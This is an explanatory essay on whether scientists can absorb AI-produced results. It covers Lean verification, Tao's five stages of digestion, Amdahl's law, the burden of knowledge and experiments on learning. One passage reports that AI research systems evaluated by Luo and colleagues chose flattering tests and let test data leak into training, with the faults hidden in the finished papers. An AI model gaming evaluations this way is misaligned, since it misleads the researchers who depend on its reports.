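# Whether scientists can keep up with results produced by AI

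## What it takes to absorb a scientific result

Scientists have absorbed a new result when they have confirmed that it is correct, understand why it holds and can build on it. For most of the history of science, largely the same people discovered results and absorbed them, so neither process could get far ahead of the other. But AI systems now produce proofs, candidate molecules and whole papers faster than specialists can read them. Whether scientists can keep up depends on how long each part of absorption takes, what limits its speed, and how much machines can accelerate it.

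A proof can be verified before mathematicians understand it. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified an AI-written proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers within about a day of its release. The proof is 17 million lines of code. In the same statement, they looked forward to explanations of its new ideas, which did not yet exist. A week later, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that mathematicians were still struggling to follow it. Experts have had more success with other AI proofs. They had already unpacked one of a weaker version of the conjecture when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared in October.

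### Verifying, understanding and building on a result

Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, through expert reading, computer checking or experiment. Understanding a result takes more than verifying it, since a person must be able to explain why it holds, spot where it would fail and adapt its ideas to other problems. Building on a result means using it in new work, such as proving another theorem or designing a drug.

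*Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, by the philosopher Marc Lange (2016), discusses a fact about pocket calculators that shows how the three differ. The digits 1 to 9 sit on the keys in a square, with 1, 2, 3 in the bottom row and 7, 8, 9 in the top row. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in order, and then in reverse, produces a six-digit number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. Each of the eight lines can be typed starting from either end, which gives sixteen numbers, all divisible by 37.

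Doing the sixteen divisions proves this. 123321 is 37 × 3,333, 741147 is 37 × 20,031, and the other fourteen numbers are also multiples of 37. The divisions leave no doubt that the result is true, but they don't show why 37 divides every number, so it could be a coincidence for all the reader can tell from them.

A second proof starts from the layout of the keys. Along any of the eight lines the digits go up or down in equal steps, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is therefore

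100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

Collecting the terms gives 111,111a + 12,210d, which equals 1,221 × (91a + 10d). Since 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37, the number is a multiple of 37 whatever a and d are.

Someone who has followed this argument can do things that the person with the sixteen divisions cannot. They can see that equal steps between the digits are enough, wherever the digits lie on the keyboard. The digits 1, 3 and 5 are not in a line on it, but they go up in equal steps, and 135531 is 37 × 3,663. The digits 1, 2 and 4 do not go up in equal steps, so the argument does not cover them, and 124421 leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 37. The algebra also works in other number systems. In base b the common factor is (b + 1)(b² + b + 1), which in base ten is 11 × 111, or 1,221. But anyone who needs to know that 37 divides 741147 can still take it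 from the list and use it without knowing why it is true.

Scholars disagree about exactly what makes the second proof an explanation. Lange thinks an explanatory proof uses the same kind of feature that made the result striking. *Explanation* (2023) gives a more formal criterion, that an explanation proves a general statement without listing cases and then applies it to the particular one. The mathematician David Gale once denied that proofs that explain differ from proofs that do not, but he later changed his mind. The definition matters less for the pace of science than the difference in ability, which anyone can test by asking about 1, 3 and 5.

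People can build quite a lot on results they have verified but do not understand, provided the new work needs only the statement of the old theorem. No mathematician can personally check everything that a new argument relies on, so most trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes computer checking as a way around this "trust bottleneck", since a checked theorem is safe to use wherever it appeared. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that people can separate use from understanding so cleanly, because those who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. The two points are compatible, since true statements help a researcher who already knows which one the next step requires, and Cohn's worry is how anyone would come to know that.

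### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) divides progress from an open problem to settled knowledge into five stages. The essay is based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao starts with a crude goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time it would allow a bad outcome.

Proof generation alone would satisfy the crude goal, but it also fills mathematicians' inboxes with wrong proofs of famous conjectures, so the second stage is verification. Nobody may be able to explain a correct proof, including the people who prompted the machine for it, so the third stage is exposition, in which someone writes up the argument so that others can follow it. The fourth stage is acceptance, in which editors and referees judge the result and other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their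 own research. In the last stage, canonicalization, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to neighbouring results and put it into textbooks. Tao calls all the work after verification "digestion". In an earlier talk, which Panidapu recounts in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Tao listed only three stages (generation, verification, digestion) and described the third as "subjective and human-paced".

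According to Tao, AI has already sped up generation and verification significantly in many cases, but its record at exposition is mixed. Its grammar and formatting are nearly flawless, but it tends to dwell on trivialities, hurry past the new idea and leave out how the result relates to earlier work. Tao expects this to improve, but he warns that polished AI prose may be easy to read and still hard to learn from, because it may lack the traces of struggle that usually survive in a human author's paper. These traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, show readers where to slow down.

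Software could help with acceptance by filtering out submissions with missing references or incoherent arguments, but Tao does not believe it can replace human referees. He considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one least suited to AI. It also produced much of the data used to train AI systems.

If the early stages speed up and the later ones do not, work piles up in front of each slow stage. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". He proposes that researchers publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a computer has verified it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share, follow and learn from. Somebody still has to find the explanation, whichever way the word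 is used.

Tao bases his ordering of the stages by speed on his experience as a mathematician, and the essay does not measure how long acceptance or canonicalization takes. His argument also asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. By October that assumption looked much safer. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a talk, Tao (2026) wrote that mathematics was already entering an era of "proof abundance".

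### How people and machines verify results

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, the one most popular among mathematicians, is also a programming language (Mitchell Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). Formalisation means writing the theorem as code, with every term defined, and then writing its proof as code. Lean turns the code into elementary logical steps, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects them. Users also run large proofs through other checkers, in the hope that a bug in one won't be in the next (Joachim Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Users can build on the definitions and known theorems in Mathlib, a shared library of about two million lines that human experts curate.

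Lean's kernel cannot check whether the code for a theorem's statement means what its author intended, so a person still has to read that statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) contains a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That person does not need to understand the proof. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems and asked Lean users to check it. A team led by Johan Commelin did, and the proof needed only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it.

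Refereeing is older than proof-checking software such as Lean, and it depends on people. An author sends a paper to a journal or conference, and an editor picks a few experts to read it, ask for corrections and recommend whether to accept it. The experts volunteer their time and get little credit for it. Alex Kontorovich, who has edited a mathematics journal, told the Simons Foundation that a journal evaluates whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean doesn't help with the second; it will certify even a trivial fact such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

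Referees check a paper less strictly than a kernel checks code. De Toffoli and Duede point out that human proofs often have gaps that readers fill from shared background knowledge, and small mistakes are common. Some errors get into print, although Panidapu adds that somebody usually finds them if the result is important enough. But a referee who works through a paper normally learns something about why the result holds, whereas running a proof through a kernel doesn't teach anyone this.

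Neither method can settle an empirical claim. A proof, as Tao notes in the October slides, needs no physical data or experiment to verify it. But if a paper reports that a certain molecule blocks a certain enzyme, a careful reader can only check the reasoning and the statistics. To test the claim itself, somebody has to make the molecule, add it to the enzyme, measure what happens and compare the outcome with a sample that lacks the molecule. Measurements vary by chance, so the experimenters repeat them. A contaminated ingredient or a badly set instrument could produce the same wrong answer every time, so a repetition in a different laboratory counts for more than another run in the first one.

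All this takes time, even with faster computers. Cells need days to grow, and patients in a drug trial may need months or years to get better or worse. Confirmation also comes in degrees, unlike the yes or no from a proof checker's kernel. Understanding can lag behind here too. People had taken aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

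### What AI research systems could do by late 2026

An AI research system is one or more AI models that carry out research tasks with little human direction. In mathematics, such systems went from school competitions to famous open problems in well under two years. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Quanta Magazine). In February 2026, models solved more than half of ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. Four systems then attempted a second batch of ten, and expert referees graded their answers on correctness and exposition. Tao reports that seven of the problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

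Larger results followed in 2026. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By Xena's count, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October, around 45% of them with some Lean code. AI also took over much of the work of formalisation. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Taylor offers instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model check their own papers. Seven specialists in formal proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

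Tao attributes this speed to the nature of mathematics. Proofs can be checked objectively and exist entirely in digital form, and a huge literature is available for training. He thinks AI performs much worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Even in mathematics, most frontier problems remained unsolved in October after massive spending on computation.

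### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers every part of absorbing a scientific result. Theoretical arguments can show which step would hold up the others if discovery became very easy, but not how long the delay would last. Experiments on learning measure how much time people need to master difficult material and what helps them. However, their subjects are usually students, and learning from a textbook is very different from a specialist's work of understanding a new proof.

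Publication statistics cover entire fields over decades, but a citation shows only that somebody used or mentioned a result, not whether they understood it. The history of long proofs before AI gives times from announcement to acceptance, though only for a few famous and atypical cases. The logs of proof assistants can date verification almost to the hour, but they don't record whether anyone understood the proof.

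Case reports from 2026 are the most direct evidence, because they record what happened when experts studied a result produced by AI. However, they favour results striking enough to write about, and most are only months old. Laboratory findings can show how much longer verification takes when it needs experiments. Journals and conferences track submissions, reviewers and delays. These records can show whether refereeing is under strain, but little about what anyone learned from the accepted papers.

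## Arguments that human understanding limits the pace of science

If AI systems can discover things much faster than people can understand them, people may end up setting the pace of science. The argument for this has three premises:

1. AI research systems produce correct results faster than people can understand them.
2. The number of people who can understand research, and the time they have for it, grow slowly.
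3. Nobody can use a result in further work until people understand it (the "waiting premise").

It follows that science can advance only as fast as people understand new results, however fast AI becomes.

The AI results of 2026 make the first premise hard to dispute in mathematics. The second is true at least in the short run, because training a specialist takes many years. Most of the disagreement is about the premise about waiting.

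### Hours of study and Amdahl's law

An example with invented figures shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that a field has 200 specialists, and that each can spend 300 hours a year (about six hours a week) studying new results, for a total of 60,000 hours. Suppose also that a typical result takes 200 person-hours to understand, counting the time of everyone who has to learn it before the field can explain it and adapt its ideas. The specialists can then absorb 300 results a year. If AI produces 3,000 in a year, they can understand a tenth that year, and the other 2,700 would take them another nine years to understand.

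If better explanations cut the time needed to understand a result to 50 hours, the same specialists could understand 1,200 of the 3,000 results produced each year, or 40 percent. If AI output then grew to 12,000 results a year, the share would fall back to 10 percent. The specialists would still understand four times as many results as before, so the percentage can mislead. Results also differ in value, so specialists who picked the best 300 out of 3,000 might miss little of importance.

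Amdahl's law gives a similar limit in terms of time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel. If a fraction s of a job stays as slow as before and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Suppose understanding takes a fifth of the research cycle. Making everything else ten times faster would make the whole cycle about 3.6 times faster, and making everything else a hundred times faster would raise this only to 4.8. Even if everything else became instant, science would speed up at most fivefold, so a ten-month project would still take two months.

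The slow share may well be larger than a fifth. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reported being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though it could often do in minutes what used to take hours. If the parts that AI took over had become instant, everything else would have filled two-thirds of the original time. This is only a rough guide to the time spent on understanding, because the remainder also includes coming up with theorems and reorganising drafts, and the 50% figure is one person's impression. dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome, where a plane ten times faster would not shorten the whole trip very much because passengers still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

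However, Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, and people may change the job. dynomight points out that if batteries cost a hundredth of what they do now, engineers would redesign the whole energy system around them. Similarly, a mathematician who can get proofs in minutes might test fifty conjectures and study only the proof of the one that turns out to matter. dynomight thinks mathematics could go a lot faster with humans still involved, but accepts that there is some limit as long as "doing math" includes understanding it.

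### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones described a slower version of the same problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). In Jones's model, inventors have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. They can spend more years in education, which leaves fewer for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues for the rest. Either way, each person can do less alone, teams become more important, and economic growth slows.

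Jones (2005), in an earlier version of the paper, drew six predictions from the model and found that data on individual inventors were consistent with all of them. The model would also explain why doctorates have become longer and why academics collaborate more. But some of these trends could have other causes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *against the burden of knowledge*, compares science to a car that needs more and more fuel, perhaps because it is climbing a hill, but perhaps because its engine is wearing out. Likewise, research may yield less for the money because institutions waste funding, or because good ideas face more obstacles to becoming products.

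Jones's model concerns the years people need to reach the frontier of a field, whereas the invented example concerns specialists who are already there. AI could add to those years by advancing the frontier without making it easier to reach. Students learn calculus in months without reading Newton because later mathematicians found shorter ways to teach it. Tao calls this work canonicalization, and if it keeps pace with new results, a field can add thousands of theorems without adding years to a doctorate.

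An AI system doesn't need years of graduate training. The burden of knowledge therefore slows science as a whole only if people have to take part in each advance, so the model alone doesn't establish the waiting premise.

### The verification-gap extrapolation

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper for a machine learning conference, defines the "verification gap" as the distance between what science produces and what people can check. Mo estimates that this gap could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years.

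Mo's calculation starts with a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that agents complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled every seven months at first, then every four months in 2024 and 2025. Five years allows at least eight doublings at the slower rate (2⁸ = 256) and fifteen at the faster one (2¹⁵ = 32,768). Mo therefore arrives at a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000, assuming that people's capacity to check results stays constant.

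Task length is a poor measure of how much there is to check. If an agent can handle one-hour tasks, a 250-fold increase would let it handle tasks that take a person about six working weeks, and a 30,000-fold increase would extend that to about fifteen years. It wouldn't necessarily produce 30,000 times as many results, and a proof that took fifteen years to find may take a referee only weeks to read. But people can run thousands of agents at once, so output could also grow faster than task length. If an agent fails half the time, somebody also has to sort the good work from the bad.

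The assumption about checking is already false in mathematics, as the quick certification of the Riemann proof showed. Mo also proposes ways to increase checking capacity in other fields, with automated tests for all results, human inspection of random samples and full review of high-stakes claims. If such measures doubled capacity every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and the gap would have grown by a factor of between 8 and about 1,000. The answer is so sensitive to the growth rates that, across Mo's range, a difference of three months in the doubling time changes it more than a hundredfold.

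Mo has a better case for the direction of change than for its size, especially in laboratory science. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories can test. Checking was already inadequate before AI did much research. Mo cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies gave statistically significant results when other scientists repeated them. But even if machines verified every result, scientists would still have to decide whether they can use those results without understanding them.

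### Understanding as the product of mathematics

Many mathematicians think that understanding is the whole point of their subject. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for work in geometry, gave the best-known statement of this view. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) opens with a passage in which Thurston denies that mathematicians are trying to fill "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He says they succeed if their work helps people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) puts the view more strongly, describing human understanding as the product of mathematics and theorems and proofs as its residue.

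In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), who left mathematical research to found a machine learning company, gives an example of what a list of theorems leaves out. Bessis recalls an old preprint whose main result, Theorem 0.5, was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. One of them, Definition 9.3, was later crucial when Bessis solved a classical problem in the field. The new language also appears in a 700-page book by other mathematicians.

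The story supports the waiting premise in cases where the next step depends on an idea in earlier work. Bessis could take the next step because of such an idea, and a certificate that Theorem 0.5 was true would not have supplied it. He separates "official math", the formal chain from axioms to theorems, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental techniques that mathematicians use to extend it. A proof assistant can check the official part. Some AI proofs may also contain good definitions that people can take away, and others may not.

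Bessis also thinks that mathematicians reward the wrong work, which affects how much time they will spend on understanding. The best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems, while definitions and exposition earn little or no credit. If AI proves the theorems, mathematicians will be left with the work that brings the least prestige. In April 2026 Bessis imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and urged mathematicians to decide in advance what they would say. The proof came seven months later, and Bessis returned to the passage in *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026).

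De Toffoli and Duede have a different reason to care about understanding. As they describe it, a traditional proof lets readers believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because any mathematician could in principle check the argument on their own. Such proofs also contain ideas that grew out of earlier mathematics and that others can develop further.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, extend this view to all of science. Some philosophers hold that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, so every correct new result counts. Heidari and Mohseni side with those who hold that it progresses when scientists become able to explain or predict more of the world. They therefore describe a verified finding that no one understands as "potential" progress, which becomes actual progress once members of the scientific community can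 explain it, criticise it and build on it. If AI output outgrows people's capacity to do this, Heidari and Mohseni expect the share of verified findings that people understand to fall, as it does in the invented example.

These writers all give good reasons to value understanding, but only Bessis's story includes a later result that depended on it. If progress means growth in human understanding, then by definition science cannot progress faster than people understand it. Someone who wants a new battery or a faster algorithm may reasonably define progress differently.

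A thought experiment by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, separates producing proofs from understanding them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt imagines a library in which superintelligent AI systems have placed every possible proof. A human mathematician could read any of the books but could never write a new proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start reading at once. "My job wouldn't even change at all," Litt told the magazine, because the job is already to try to understand things.

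Discovery takes no time in Litt's library, so people learn mathematics only as fast as they can read it. But an engineer who needed one theorem could take it off the shelf and use it the same afternoon. The library also contains no errors, unlike the output of current models. After the first round of First Proof, Litt said that the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems and had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

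### Using results without understanding them

Medicine offers clear counterexamples to the premise that science must wait for human understanding. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni note that they still use lithium to treat bipolar disorder without one. Doctors used both because trials and experience showed that patients benefited.

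Waiting for scientists to understand a result can also lead to deaths. Suppose an AI-designed drug has passed its clinical trials and would save 1,000 people a month. If a regulator held it back for two years so that biologists could work out its mechanism, 24,000 more people would die. The trials also take time, but they produce evidence that the drug is safe and effective. A further delay just to explain how it works is much harder to justify.

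Heidari and Mohseni accept this. Under their proposal, doctors could use such a drug straight away, and the scientific record would list it as verified but not yet understood. Authors who rely on such a finding in their arguments would have to say so, and funders would pay for work to explain it. They also warn that when people rely on things nobody understands, they lose some of their ability to anticipate what might go wrong and correct it. A doctor who knows how a drug works is more likely to predict which patients it could harm. This is a reason to explain the drug soon, but it doesn't require patients to wait for the explanation.

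In an emergency, scientists may want to skip understanding during the research itself and hand both the experiments and their interpretation to AI. Heidari and Mohseni would permit this when the stakes are exceptional, provided that the people affected or their representatives agree through a democratic process, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later study. Democratic decisions take time, so in a fast epidemic the rule would probably help only if a legislature had approved it beforehand. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that their proposal would unavoidably divert money from finding new results to explaining ones that already work.

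Another objection is that scientists have always relied on things they do not personally understand. Few physicists could derive all the results that their instruments depend on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a scientist stopped doing a task, the knowledge usually passed to someone others could question, such as a toolmaker or a specialist, whereas AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. This difference matters if the AI later fails or becomes unavailable. Until then, a result that works is just as usable whether or not a specialist can explain it.

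### AI systems that build on and explain their own results

The waiting premise faces a more general difficulty if AI systems can also do the research that builds on their own results. A system that has proved a theorem can use it to prove another without anyone understanding either. Heidari and Mohseni consider whether AI systems might count as members of the scientific community, so that their understanding would be part of the community's. They answer that people do science for human ends, and that an AI's understanding serves those ends only if people come to share it. This argument is about the purpose of science, and it gives no reason to think that AI systems would slow down.

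Errors might slow AI-driven research, however. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) warns that systematic errors can compound in pipelines where AI proposes, tests and interprets without outside correction. If, for illustration, each step in a chain of findings relied on the one before and had a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step chain would be right only about 60% of the time. Proofs in Lean largely avoid this problem, though a mistaken definition at the start could still undermine every result that depends on it. In biology or materials science, each step would need its own experiment to check it.

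People can in principle check a chain of experiments without understanding it, but in practice they often need to understand it. Mo describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two AI systems that carry out machine learning research. The systems sometimes chose tests that made their results look better or let test data leak into training. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the code and the full record of the work to find them. A reader who cannot follow what a system did is unlikely to notice that its experiments addressed the wrong question. Another AI could look for such faults, but somebody would need independent grounds for trusting it, and Heidari and Mohseni argue that for now this requires people who understand the subject.

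AI could also ease the bottleneck by explaining its results well enough for people to keep up. Jeannot is wary of this and compares AI-made theories to the moves of a chess engine, which even the best grandmasters cannot always explain. Scientists might end up needing AI to explain theories as well as to find them, and Jeannot sees no obvious way out of that dependence. But it may be temporary, just as students depend on teachers only while they learn. Heidari and Mohseni, who are not enthusiastic about automation, accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. Their test is whether researchers can explain and defend the work without the AI.

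Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, propose that every proof must have at least one version that people can understand, which they call a projection. The projection has to stay within set limits on resources, and somebody has to measure how far it departs from the original. This measurement matters because a projection can be clear but wrong about what the proof depends on, and a proof assistant that accepted the original would not catch the mistake.

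Good explanations therefore raise the limit but do not remove it. If understanding takes a fifth of the research cycle, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 5 times. Explanations that made understanding four times faster would cut it to a twentieth of the original cycle and raise the limit to 20 times. How much further the limit could rise depends on how quickly people can learn difficult material from a good teacher, which psychologists can measure.

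### What remains of the waiting premise

Not every result has to wait for people to understand it before it can be used. Patients have benefited from lithium without an explanation of how it works, and AI systems can use one another's theorems even if no person has read the proofs. It is therefore not true in general that science can advance only as fast as people understand it.

The argument still holds in two cases. People have to understand a result before they can extend its ideas themselves, as Bessis did with Definition 9.3, and before they can check research whose faults only an informed reader would notice. How much this limits the pace of science depends on how often such cases arise. Suppose that understanding takes a fifth of the research cycle when people insist on it for every result. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to fivefold. If people need to understand only one result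 in ten, understanding takes up 2% of the original cycle on average, and the limit rises to fiftyfold.

Thurston's view also still holds as a view about what mathematicians want. If someone studies mathematics in order to understand it, a million unread theorems don't bring them closer to that goal, though Litt's library shows that this need not be a sad prospect. But Thurston's view gives an engineer no reason to wait until people understand a theorem before using it.

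People also have to choose which results deserve their time. Heidari and Mohseni would start with findings whose failure would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, and those that many other findings depend on. They want people to keep control of such choices even if an AI could predict them perfectly, just as citizens would still hold an election if a computer could predict the winner. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking, like spectators, what will happen to it.

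But choosing what to study also takes time. Suppose the 200 specialists in the invented example need two hours to judge whether a result is worth studying. Judging 3,000 results would take 6,000 hours, a tenth of the time they have in a year. Judging 30,000 would take all 60,000 hours, leaving no time to study any of them. The specialists could let AI draw up the shortlist, and probably would, but then they would be choosing only among results that an AI had already picked.

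## Experiments on how people learn difficult material

How long a specialist needs to understand a new result depends partly on how fast people read, how much they can keep in mind at once and how quickly they improve with practice. Psychologists have measured all three, mostly in students and volunteers. Some newer experiments, closer to the situation in science, test whether people can learn ideas that a machine found first and whether they learn more or less when an AI helps them.

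### Reading speed and the 10-bit estimate

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. Psychologists had often given 300 as the normal rate, partly because early experimenters used short, easy passages. People who read English as a second language, as many scientists do, are slower. Even after a speed-reading course, nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without losing much of the meaning.

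A 166-page proof with 400 words on each page would take less than five hours to read at 238 words per minute. Specialists usually need far longer than that to understand one, so they must spend most of their time on something other than reading. Reading speed matters more for computer code. If each of the 17 million lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had ten words, reading them at the same speed would take about six years of full-time work, so anyone who wants to understand that proof needs a much shorter version.

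Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, suggest a more general speed limit. They estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) An expert typist, for example, types two words a second, or about ten letters. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which makes about 10 bits per second. Champions at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspect it for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so they take in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 per second.

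The figure is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including these would make the total much higher, but he found their argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the rate also covers only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder doesn't count because the text stays the same.

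This limit is too high to explain why proofs take so long to understand. At one bit per letter and five letters per word, the 166-page proof contains about 332,000 bits, so a reader taking in 10 bits per second would finish in about nine hours. But the typist's speed depends on knowing English. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random letters, and a newcomer to a field may find its proofs almost as hard to predict.

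### Working memory and chunking

Prior knowledge also affects how much a person can hold in working memory, which keeps information available while someone is thinking. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many kinds of experiment in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that young adults can hold about four items. In one common task, people see some coloured squares for a fraction of a second and then say whether one has changed colour. They rarely make mistakes with up to three squares, but make more as the number grows.

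The limit applies to "chunks", which are pieces of information that long-term memory has tied together so that a person can recall them as one. For example, an expert can prove in one line that every group with seven elements is commutative, meaning that combining two elements in either order gives the same result. The proof is that seven is prime, groups of prime size are cyclic, and cyclic groups are commutative.

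A student who learned the definition of a group yesterday will struggle with this line. To that student, a group is still five separate items: a set of elements, a rule for combining them and three conditions that the rule has to meet. The word "cyclic" adds to these.

Over the next few weeks the student works with examples, such as the hours on a clock and the rotations of a square. The conditions appear together so often that the student comes to recall them all at once as "group", which takes up only one place in memory. The same happens with "cyclic", which means that combining one element with itself repeatedly produces all the others. Later, the fact that groups of prime size are cyclic also becomes a chunk, and the student can use it without repeating the proof.

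An expert therefore needs to hold only three items in mind to follow the line, which leaves room the novice didn't have to ask what would happen with six elements instead of seven. Six isn't prime, so the argument no longer works. The theorem is also false for six elements, because the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle form a group of six elements that is not commutative.

William Chase and Herbert Simon found evidence for chunking in a 1973 experiment with three chess players. They showed each player positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly on the first try, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost this advantage. The sample was very small, but later studies with more players found the same pattern,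 except that masters kept a slight advantage on random boards.

Chunks take a long time to build and don't transfer well. Chase and two colleagues trained a student for more than 200 hours to repeat strings of spoken digits. The student's limit rose from seven digits to almost eighty, largely because the student, a keen runner, turned the digits into race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, the limit dropped back to about six.

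An expert can therefore absorb an AI proof quickly if it uses familiar ideas, but loses much of this advantage if it depends on new ones. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes measuring this difference by the length of a proof without the definitions and theorems that its readers share. An AI can make this part unnecessarily long by repeating a pattern many times without defining a term for it. Letovsky offers this as a hypothesis, but it fits the memory experiments, since a good definition lets readers remember the pattern as a single chunk.

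### How quickly students improve with practice

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) measured how fast people pick up small new skills. They analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets on students, from elementary school to college, who used practice software in mathematics, science and languages. The software corrected students' mistakes as they worked. After a lesson or some reading, but before any practice, students answered about 65% of questions correctly, with averages of about 55% in the lower half of a class and 75% in the upper half. But both halves then improved at a similar rate, about 2.5 percentage points with each attempt.

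The researchers did their calculations in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This scale reflects that improving from 95% to 97% is harder than from 55% to 57%. Each attempt added about 0.1, so it takes seven or eight attempts to go from 65% (0.62 in log odds) to 80% (1.39), the level the researchers counted as mastery. According to The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, students who started above average needed fewer than four attempts and those who started below average needed more than thirteen, mainly because of their different starting points.

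The mathematics teacher Justin Skycak disputes this reading in *Critique of Paper*. Skycak points out that students at the 75th percentile gained about 1.5 times as much per attempt as those at the 25th, or twice as much in log odds, so their learning rates don't seem similar. A more serious objection is that the researchers started measuring only after the first lesson, so any difference in how much students learned from that lesson looks like prior knowledge.

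Skycak also describes a gifted pupil who got the top mark in a calculus exam after about 400 practice problems, while a class that worked through about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of 5. This one case does not overturn a result from thousands of ordinary students, but scientists are more likely than most people to resemble that pupil, so the average student may be a poor guide to how fast scientists learn.

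A larger replication weakens Skycak's first objection but not the second. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, studied more than 15,000 students on six geometry topics. They report that the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate ranged from about 4% to 26% of the average, depending on the topic. They work for the company that makes the software, and they warn that the statistical model is still new. Its estimates of how much students differ can change a great deal depending on which practice attempts are included. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes a similar pattern in college chemistry, where students' mathematics preparation affected their starting point much more than their learning rate.

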